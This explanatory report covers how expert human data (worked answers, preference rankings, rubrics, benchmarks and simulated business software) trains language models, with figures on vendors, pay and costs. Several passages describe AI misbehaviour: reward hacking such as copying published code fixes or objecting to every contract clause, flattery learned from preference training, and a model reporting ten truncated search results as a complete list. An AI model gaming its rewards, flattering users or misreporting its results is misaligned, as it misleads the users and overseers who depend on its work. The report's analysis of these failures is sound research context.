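# Spending on expert human data, and what it shows about AI developers' reliance on human knowledge

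## How human knowledge enters a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine which token comes next, and training adjusts them until the output is good. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), do this in stages. People contribute to every stage by supplying text they wrote for other purposes, worked answers, judgements of quality, or problems with known solutions.

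A growing part of that supply is expert data, which developers pay doctors, lawyers, engineers and people with doctorates to produce for training. These purchases suggest that models still depend on human knowledge, but checking this requires knowing what each stage of training takes from people and what the model learns on its own.

### Predicting text

The first stage, pretraining, uses up most of the text. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this forecast with the token the writer actually used, then shifts the parameters so that the writer's token becomes slightly more probable. In symbols, training reduces the sum of

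$$-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

over every position $t$ in the text, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. A confident correct forecast adds almost nothing to the sum, and a confident wrong one adds a lot.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens of text for its model Claude Opus 5, a total that includes machine-written text and some material from later stages of training.

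Most people who contribute at this stage don't know it, because they wrote their forum posts, textbooks and code for other readers. Nobody labels the parts of this text that matter. The model learns grammar, facts and the usual steps of an argument because each improves its predictions.

What comes out is a good forecaster of documents and an unreliable assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. They showed it a short computer program and asked what a certain list in the program was for. GPT-3 returned four multiple-choice options and no answer, which is a perfectly plausible way for an exam paper to continue. (It did answer the question about half the time.)

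### Copying worked answers

Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Other developers widely adopted the team's sequence of steps.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a vendor of training data. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are worked answers for a model to imitate. The training set held about 13,000 prompts with their answers. Contractors wrote more than 11,000 of the prompts, since customers rarely sent GPT-3 prompts that looked like instructions. The researchers also made several training examples from a single instruction to enlarge the set. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 88 for the customers' prompts.

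Supervised fine-tuning, the step that uses such material, has the same learning rule as pretraining, which is to make the writer's next token more probable. The difference is that the writer now knows the text is for training a model.

The thirteen thousand short answers probably taught GPT-3 which of the responses it could already produce were the ones people wanted. So little text can't have taught it much about the world. InstructGPT's behaviour fits this reading. It could answer questions about code and follow instructions in French, although code and languages other than English made up a tiny part of the data from contractors. The way OpenAI chose contractors fits too. It screened them for how well they spotted sensitive content and how often they agreed with its own researchers, not for professional knowledge, and generally told them to skip evaluations that called for expertise they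 lacked. Developers can't skip those cases if they want a model to draft contracts or interpret scans.

Copying human solutions also has a drawback. People who write out a solution tend to leave out the false starts and the checking, so a model that imitates the solution isn't trained on those steps. Guo and colleagues argue that such answers can keep a model from finding good ways of reasoning on its own.

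### Learning from people's preferences

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program makes behaviour that scored well more likely in future. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and its score is called the reward. The model can learn this way without being shown a right answer, as long as someone or something can tell a better attempt from a worse one.

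For InstructGPT that someone was again the team of contractors. They took about 33,000 prompts and, for each, ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the work went a long way. Ouyang and colleagues then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$, and it treats the gap between two numbers as a forecast of what a contractor would choose:

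$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. A contractor would be equally likely to pick either of two answers with equal scores, and would pick an answer that leads by two points about 88% of the time.

The reinforcement learning step used 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels. InstructGPT wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted InstructGPT's parameters to raise the scores. A penalty for differing too much from the fine-tuned model kept it from producing text that the reward model scored too highly.

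People contributed comparisons, while the model generated every answer and learned by trial and error what raised the score. Contractors preferred the output of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. Most of these judges had supplied the preferences used in training, which could have biased the result, but a separate group of contractors who had produced none of the data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The two fine-tuning runs for the large model together took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

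InstructGPT learned some of its contractors' habits along with their knowledge. One of its answers was that there is no way to accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this caution came from their instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. Contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor to save money.

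### Rewards that a program can check

A program can check some answers, for example by comparing the result of a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks in place of the reward model. *DéjàQ* (2026) formally defines the reward as 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one, again with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for choosing this method over human preferences: when a program can check every task, there is no reward model whose errors might outweigh the training signal.

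DeepSeek ran an unusually clean trial of the idea. Guo and colleagues took DeepSeek-V3-Base straight from pretraining, skipped the demonstrations, and trained it on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For each question the model made 16 attempts. The training program scored each attempt relative to the others on the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

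where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, std is the standard deviation (a measure of spread), and $A_i$ says how strongly to encourage or discourage that attempt. Suppose four attempts out of 16 are correct and set aside a small extra reward for formatting. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the question teaches the model nothing. A question is therefore useful only while the model gets it right some of the time, and a model that keeps improving needs a supply of harder ones.

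Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and the model made a little over five million attempts in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try second approaches, though no one had shown it an example of either.

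*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the method as dispensing with the need for human feedback. This is accurate for the scoring of individual attempts but otherwise misleading, because the method required existing problems with reliable answers or tests. Guo and colleagues also point out that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which allowed the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

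The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to imitation, using a few thousand worked examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The score on a test of instruction-following rose from 46.6% to 71.7%, but the score on the mathematics competition fell from 77.9% to 59.0%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Further rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning brought the final model, DeepSeek-R1, to 83.3% on instruction-following and 79.8% on the mathematics competition.

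For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek still paid for human annotation and kept the reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Longer training against a reward model can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task as intended.

A correct-or-incorrect verdict also carries very little information per attempt, while a demonstration shows every step. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open question when the verdict alone is enough and when a model needs richer teaching. Researchers have extended verifiable rewards well beyond single answers. *MInTRL* (2026) cites several projects in which models use tools over long tasks inside an environment (the software setting in which a model acts during training) and are rewarded based on the outcome.

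### Imitation and experience

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both train a model to imitate what people wrote, so a model that did this perfectly would write exactly as those people do. A model learns from experience when the consequences of its actions shape what it does next time. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) describes how Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a long-standing advocate of reinforcement learning, illustrates the difference with a video of an infant crawling around a play area and examining toys. Training on human preferences falls between the two, because the model makes its own attempts but the consequence is a person's opinion of them, or a prediction of that opinion.

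Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They expect further progress to come mainly from data that models generate by interacting with their surroundings, which will eventually far exceed the amount of human data.

Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language that a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million of its own. Silver and Sutton note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, and they expect a small amount of human data to make a large amount of independent learning possible.

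Developers' disclosures from 2026 show that they still use both. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists instruction examples, reinforcement learning data and human preferences among the post-training material for its Gemini 3 Pro family, and mentions private scientific reasoning and mathematics datasets from outside suppliers. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes engaging workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Neither company discloses how many people did this work or how much it spent on it.

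Vendors' sales suggest that spending on human data is rising. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* cites a Bloomberg report that Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. It is unclear why developers would pay experts more each year if they expected models to learn mainly from experience.

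## What experts are paid to produce

Learning from experience also takes expert work, because good problems and reliable ways to score a model's attempts are hard to find outside mathematics and programming. Experts used to sell developers mainly answers and opinions, but they now also sell problems and written standards for judging the model's attempts.

### Answers, problems and standards

In a demonstration, an expert writes the answer, which vendors often call a golden output. Some contractors also write a reasoning trace, which sets out every step behind the answer as if a chatbot were thinking to itself. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a magazine report based on interviews with more than 30 of these workers, describes both. A trace includes some of the steps that worked answers usually leave out, though perhaps not the false starts.

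With comparisons and grades, the model writes the answers and the expert judges them. A doctor might read two replies to a patient and pick the better one, or give each a mark out of ten. The choice or mark doesn't include the doctor's reasons, so the reward model has to infer them from many examples.

For a hard question with a checkable answer, the expert supplies the problem and a short answer key, such as a number, and the model works out the solution itself. Developers use these questions for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where easy ones are useless. Mercor, a data vendor, therefore asks contractors for "stumpers", requests that make the current model fail.

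A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria for judging attempts at one task. A grader, usually another model, checks each attempt against the list, and the total score becomes the reward. Unlike a doctor's comparison, which covers only the answers the doctor has read, a rubric can score any number of attempts without further work from its writer.

A test set, or benchmark, combines problems with a way of scoring them. Developers keep it out of training and use it to measure what a model can do. It still influences training, because developers use poor results to decide what data to buy next. Scale AI sells both tests and training data, and The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) describes a strategy in which a developer uses Scale's tests to find its model's weak spots and then, ideally, buys the missing data from Scale.

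One contractor often produces several of these for the same task. On a Mercor project that Dzieza describes, hundreds of people each wrote a prompt, then the ideal response, then a checklist that defined it. Each task took several hours.

Many rubrics also contain the answer. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample task about the purchase of a heating and air-conditioning wholesaler. The first criterion in its rubric is that investors' net annual return in one scenario is 29.79%, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. The banker's expertise went into setting up the problem and calculating that figure, so someone without that expertise can apply the criterion.

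### Why buyers turned to professionals

In the early 2010s most labelling was piecework that almost anyone could do. Thousands of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, earned pennies for labelling pictures of cats and dogs. Scale AI later organised similar work for self-driving cars, with people drawing boxes around stop signs and traffic cones.

Chatbots made the judgements harder. *Feeding the machine* points out that judging whether medical advice is good takes medical training. Surge AI, a vendor that recruited more selectively than Scale and paid around $30 an hour, grew quickly by supplying better ratings. In early 2024 Scale itself asked Mercor, then essentially a staffing agency, for 1,200 software engineers.

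Hiring better judges solved only part of the problem. A model trained on preferences can raise its score by flattering users, which is much easier to learn than checking facts against reliable sources. Even when experts did the judging, the models often only sounded more expert, and models that passed bar exams still invented case law.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 showed how much a model could improve through trial and error when a program could check its results. Programs can't check whether a legal brief is good, so developers paid thousands of lawyers, consultants and other professionals, through vendors such as Mercor and Surge, to write criteria for good work in their fields.

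The quantities are large if the sellers' accounts are right. People who work on rubrics told The Verge that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on a single one. People in the data industry said that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At ten hours each, a hundred thousand rubrics would take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work, though many rubrics surely take less time.

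Demand is strongest for work that is both valuable and fairly easy to check. Vendors rank software engineering first, followed by finance and consulting. Law is also popular, but legal work has proved harder to verify.

Meta also sped up the change in June 2025 by buying 49% of Scale and hiring its chief executive. Rival developers no longer saw Scale as neutral, so they took their orders elsewhere. Demand tripled overnight at Handshake, a careers network for students and graduates that had recently started selling expert data.

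Professionals joined the older workforce without replacing it. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, says developers are buying more of the old kinds of data too. Experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

### From a lawyer's checklist to a reward

An invented example shows how a rubric works in training. A lawyer takes a contract for business software and writes the task: "My client is the buyer. List the terms it should not accept as they stand, and suggest new wording for the worst one." The lawyer has found two serious problems in the contract and writes five criteria, with weights that add up to 20. The model attempts the task, and the grader marks each criterion as met or not met.

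| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Points out that the cap on the supplier's liability also covers data breaches | 6 | Yes |
| Points out that the contract renews itself unless the client gives 90 days' notice | 5 | No |
| Proposes wording that takes data breaches out of the cap | 4 | Yes |
| Raises no objection to standard, harmless clauses | 3 | Yes |
| Gives the clause number for each problem it raises | 2 | Yes |

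Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward for an answer $\hat y$ to a prompt $x$ as the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight:

$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The attempt in the table earns 15 out of 20, so its reward is 0.75. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion.

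Suppose the model makes three more attempts, which earn 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation about 0.18. Under DeepSeek's method of scoring attempts relative to one another, the first attempt gets about +1.4 and the last about −1.4, so training makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the last less likely. All four would have failed under a pass-or-fail rule, and the model would have learned nothing from the task. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *APEX-Agents* that the share of criteria met can be more informative for training than a pass mark, because it rewards partial progress.

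Training makes neither of the two middling attempts more or less likely, even if they have different faults. One might have caught the renewal clause and missed the liability cap (5 + 3 + 2), while the other caught and rewrote the cap but gave no clause numbers and objected to harmless terms (6 + 4). A client might much prefer one of them, but the training program receives the same score for both, because the lawyer's weights happen to add up to 10 each time.

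The fourth criterion is meant to prevent reward hacking. Without it, a model could earn credit for the first two by objecting to every clause in the contract. The lawyer has to foresee exploits like this, which requires knowing how models behave as well as knowing contracts.

The reward also depends on the grader applying the criteria correctly. Vidgen and colleagues, who work at Mercor, had experts label 747 criterion checks without seeing the results from their grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The grader agreed with the experts 98.5% of the time. This is reassuring for short true-or-false statements about ordinary answers, but it is weaker evidence that the grader would be accurate on answers from a model trained against it for thousands of steps.

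### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether such rewards improve a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on either about 20,000 medical prompts or about 20,000 science prompts. The model answered each prompt 16 times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

The researchers had other OpenAI models draft all the rubrics in the main experiments because human-written ones were scarce and expensive. The models worked from reference answers that experts or stronger models had written.

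The best way to use the rubrics was to show them to the grader and have it give one overall mark instead of adding up weights. Compared with training on marks from a grader that had no rubric, this raised scores by a relative 31% at most on HealthBench, a medical test set, and a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench results, so part of that gain may come from the model learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions is harder to explain that way.

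A further experiment compared different kinds of guidance, including rubrics by physicians. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What guided the training | Score on the 1,000 test conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's marks, no guidance | 23.9% |
| Grader's marks, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
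| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitation performed worst, which fits the move away from demonstrations. The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model drafted from a good answer. This result is more credible because Scale sells expert data and had little to gain from finding it.

The AI-written rubrics lost about four points when the model writing them had no reference answer. Without one, they beat the grader that read the reference answer by only 0.3 points, although Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" that grader. Weighting the criteria by importance also mattered little. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

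These results come from one small model in two fields. They suggest that having a good answer to work from matters more than having an expert write each criterion.

Rubrics can also help where a program can already check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is right.

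### Test sets written by professionals

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 clinical conversations. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for grading the answers, and a GPT-4 model applies them. In one conversation, someone asks about an unresponsive neighbour. The answer earns credit for advising the person to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria.

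OpenAI also built GDPval, which covers 44 occupations in nine major sectors of the US economy. Its tasks imitate pieces of real work.

Mercor used its pool of contractors to build its own series, the AI Productivity Index or APEX. For the 2025 version, Bencheck and colleagues interviewed applicants for 30 to 45 minutes and paid the promising ones to take a test in writing prompts and rubrics. The 137 people they chose had more than seven years' experience on average. These experts wrote 400 cases, 100 each for investment bankers, management consultants, corporate lawyers and primary care doctors, and estimated that a typical case would take a professional 2.7 hours.

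Reviewers approved or rejected each prompt before its author wrote the rubric, which averaged about 15 criteria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and a model's score was the average share of criteria it met. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 led with 67.0%.

APEX-Agents, from January 2026, is closer to office work. The 256 contributors averaged almost 13 years' experience and included former McKinsey consultants and Morgan Stanley bankers. They first worked in teams on 33 invented projects, producing emails, spreadsheets and slide decks. They then wrote 480 tasks that a model can complete only by using those files, and tested drafts on leading models as they went.

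Each task has about four criteria, and a model must meet all of them to pass. To check the tasks, other experts did 96 of them from scratch, taking 1.37 hours each on average. This revealed minor faults in 10% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score at launch, 24.0%.

Models have improved a great deal on both. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists top scores, as of late November 2026, of 81.1% on the test of single answers, now called APEX-1, and 84.2% on APEX-Agents. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon held these records. APEX-Agents scores from before and after September aren't strictly comparable, because Mercor (2026) issued a revised version, 1.1, that month. But the best score had already doubled to 49.6% by June, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

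Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score on GDPval's public tasks, at 88.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads on HealthBench Professional with 64.5%. Physicians wrote that benchmark's 525 tasks, which cover the questions clinicians bring to a chatbot.

Models still score lower on new tasks written by experts. After Mercor's contractors wrote 132 more tasks in the style of GDPval, Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% on the extended version. Scores may have fallen because the new tasks are harder, or because developers tuned their models to the public ones. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that models still have gaps, since it advertises more than 50,000 ready-made training tasks on the page that reports this score.

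Models also score low on a test that Mercor runs with the legal AI company Harvey. Lawyers wrote the test's 1,749 tasks, which call for finished memos and marked-up contracts, and no model scores above 27.4%.

These tests cover mostly well-paid work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 test sets to official job descriptions and found that only 208 of 923 occupations had even one task with five or more test questions. The tests cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries, although AI could affect both jobs about equally. Mercor warns that counting only 29 test sets understates the true coverage.

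### Pay and working conditions

Pay varies more by vendor than by profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's count of advertised rates from 7 November to 4 December 2026, gives the median hourly rate on each platform:

| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
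| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of the pay gap between platforms arises because they recruit in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offers more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

Some individual advertisements offer more than the medians. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reports up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) gives a higher figure in its headline.

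Hourly rates are a poor guide to income, because the work is irregular. Lora Kelley reports in *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a job listing for people with a degree and a few years' experience, offers $50 to $60 an hour, so $133 is between two and three hours' work. The job is independent contracting for 10 to 20 hours a week, on projects that may end early.

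Many projects do end early. A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya joined a Mercor project that stopped two days later, and within the week a supervisor announced that it was over. A later project was almost the same but paid $8 an hour less and also required her to stump the model. In November 2025 Mercor closed a project that paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to tag Instagram videos for Meta, then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour.

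Part of the cause is the way developers buy data. A developer notices its model is weak in chemistry, and a vendor finds chemists. They produce a batch of tasks, then wait while the developer trains on it and looks at the effect. The developer may then ask for slightly different tasks, ask for organic chemists only, or decide it has enough. Vendors often get little warning themselves, and they keep extra people on call so they can restart quickly.

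Dzieza's sources chose to talk to him, mostly under pseudonyms, so their experience may be worse than average. He also met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. A Mercor spokesperson told him that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job from project work. In the six months before his report, workers filed three class actions against Mercor, arguing that it controls them too closely to call them independent contractors.

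Some of that control is meant to protect what vendors sell, which is verified human expertise. Vendors forbid contractors to use AI for the work, partly because they fear model collapse, the gradual decline in quality when models train on other models' output. Mercor has contractors install a program called Insightful, which records what they do on their computers and can flag time as unproductive.

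The checks don't always work. Managers cut one retail expert's target for each stumper from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned Insightful off, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her question too hard for them, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Vendor employees told Dzieza that screening out such material is a constant battle. Developers who pay for human expertise are therefore also getting some machine-written text, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much.

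Stumping the models has also become harder. A contractor with a master's degree in linguistics had written three or four rubrics a week for a year. Late in 2025 the models began to find the right papers for any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he struggled to finish even one a week. The project ended soon afterwards. When he looked for another, he found only requests for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

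## Training environments and the expert work inside them

A rubric is enough to score a memo that a model writes in one go. But office work also involves finding the right file, updating a record and noticing when a search has missed something, and a model can practise those steps only if it has software to work in. Vendors therefore sell environments, many of which are copies of ordinary business applications.

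Whether buying environments is a bet on experience instead of human knowledge, as it appears to be, depends on who makes them.

### The parts of an environment

Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment companies and at large and small developers how this trade works, half of them on calls and half in writing. Epoch AI, a research group, published the results in January 2026. Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions a model can take and everything that determines what those actions do, such as files or the state of a simulated application. A task is an instruction plus a grader, which scores the result. People in the trade use these words loosely, and some use "environment" to include the tasks as well.

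An environment can be built from a code repository, where programmers keep a project's code and its history. For example, an online shop's code might add the wrong delivery charge to heavy parcels. The environment holds the code as it was before anyone fixed this fault, along with an operating system and tools for reading, editing and running files. The instruction describes the fault. The model reads the files, edits the code, tries out the result and submits its work. The grader then checks that the tests that failed because of the fault now pass and that the tests that passed before still do, so a fix that breaks the checkout is rejected. The training program restores the original files for the next attempt.

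Programmers record real software faults together with the repairs, so nobody has to invent faults for these tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how a project called SWE-rebench built tasks from about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Among other conditions, at least one test had to fail before the repair, and all the failing tests had to pass after it. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every twenty proposed changes. The programmers wrote the code, repairs and tests for their own reasons, much like the people who wrote the text used in pretraining. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers now acquire defunct startups just to get another private code repository to make tasks from.

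Spreadsheet work rarely leaves such a neat record, so a vendor has to build more from scratch. Engineers write a working copy of Excel, and someone fills a sheet with invented sales. The task might be to create a pivot table (a summary that groups and adds up rows) showing revenue by region. The grader compares the model's table with a reference solution, which someone also had to prepare. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one because setting up a repository is cheap.

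Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* that models practising on live websites could disturb other users, that many sites block automated visitors, and that a live site is hard to reset after each attempt.

### A shop built for training

Surge AI's environment CoreCraft is a fictional online shop for computer parts, where the model works in customer support. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 2,500 records, such as customers, orders and warranties, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. The environment retains problems found in real company data, such as conflicting timestamps and a search tool that returns at most ten results without warning that there are more. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was asked for all of November's orders for a product, it got exactly ten, going back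 only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list.

The Surge team used 1,000 CoreCraft tasks to train GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM 4.6 made 16 attempts at each task, with a separate copy of the shop for each attempt. Each attempt's reward was the share of an expert's rubric criteria that its final reply met. After one pass through the tasks, GLM 4.6 met every criterion on 36.8% of 150 tasks it had not trained on, up from 25.4% before training.

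It also improved on tests written by other groups. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks, its score rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, even though many of the tasks, such as grading students' assignments, have nothing to do with computer parts. Mehta and colleagues credit the realism and variety of the training tasks and the experts' rubrics. They may be right, but they ran no comparison with simpler tasks or rubrics. Surge also has a financial interest in this explanation because it sells environments.

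The paper's acknowledgements list the labour involved unusually clearly. Experts designed the tasks, engineers wrote the software, annotators filled the shop with consistent records, and expert evaluators read the models' attempts to see how they failed.

### What makes a task worth buying

Since a pass-or-fail task is useful only while the model passes it some of the time, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model passes with probability $p$ and makes $n$ attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

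$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a model passes a task 2% of the time, its chance of at least one success is about 28% in 16 attempts and 73% in 64. Hard tasks therefore need more computing as well as more careful writing.

A task that a model never passes may be hard, or it may be broken. The founder of one environment company would trust such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer, which means paying for more expert time. Interviewees also wanted a range of difficulty. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of zero, 5% and 30%, so that the model starts to solve some of the hardest ones as it improves. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer might drop it.

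Buyers worried most about reward hacking. In a coding environment, a model may search for a published solution or look in the repository's history for a later version that already contains the fix. The copied solution passes the tests, so training makes the model more likely to look up the answer next time. Deleting the later versions prevents the model from copying them, but there are usually other ways to cheat. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check for them. According to Barber and Denain, models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but it remained a top concern.

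Graders that apply rubrics have weak spots too. The first version of Mercor's APEX-Agents test rewarded noncommittal answers. The version released in September corrected this fault (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*).

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Surge tries to catch such faults before training starts. The expert who writes a criterion first marks an answer by hand and confirms that the grading model gives the same verdict. The expert then edits the answer to reverse the correct verdict and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader flagged the words "his heart", so the expert had to specify that alliteration means repeating the stressed consonants at the start of words.

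All this checking limits how fast the trade can grow. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality are hard, partly because contractors may hand in a chatbot's work as their own. One founder said their company could sell more if it could produce more tasks at the required standard. The software is often poor too. A researcher at one developer complained that everyone has AI throw together buggy copies of websites, many useless for training.

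Buyers can't assume that a difficult test is a good one. In a talk reported by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Cai criticised vendors for collecting cases where a model disagrees with their experts, packaging them as a hard test, and selling data to improve scores on it. Such a test may be hard because of how the vendor selected the cases, and may be a poor measure of the work it is supposed to represent.

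### Prices and a worked budget

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's sources, though a very complex software task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website sells for about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product such as the workplace messaging service Slack. The blogger andersonbcdefg writes in *Don't build an RL environment startup* that developers regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of the sales software Salesforce and the project-tracking tool Linear.

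Two founders independently said that developers pay roughly four to five times as much for an environment or task that the vendor won't sell to anyone else. These prices date from January 2026, and Barber and Denain expected the trade to look quite different within a year.

The cost of running the attempts is harder to pin down. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of $2,400 per task by Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. The three write for Mechanize, a company that builds environments for software engineering. In August 2025 they projected that an attempt would soon take about 500,000 tokens. They priced these at $15 per million, the rate customers then paid for output from Grok 4, a model from the developer xAI. They assumed 64 attempts per training run and five runs that use the same task:

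$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 \times 5 = \$2{,}400$$

That is 320 attempts at $7.50 each.

These figures are enough for an illustrative budget. Suppose a developer buys one environment for $300,000 and 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each, then spends $2,400 on compute for each task. The total is $3.7 million. The table also shows the low and high ends of the usual price range.

| Price per task | Total | Compute | Task writing | Environment |
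|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2.9 million | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| $1,000 | $3.7 million | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| $2,000 | $4.7 million | 51% | 43% | 6% |

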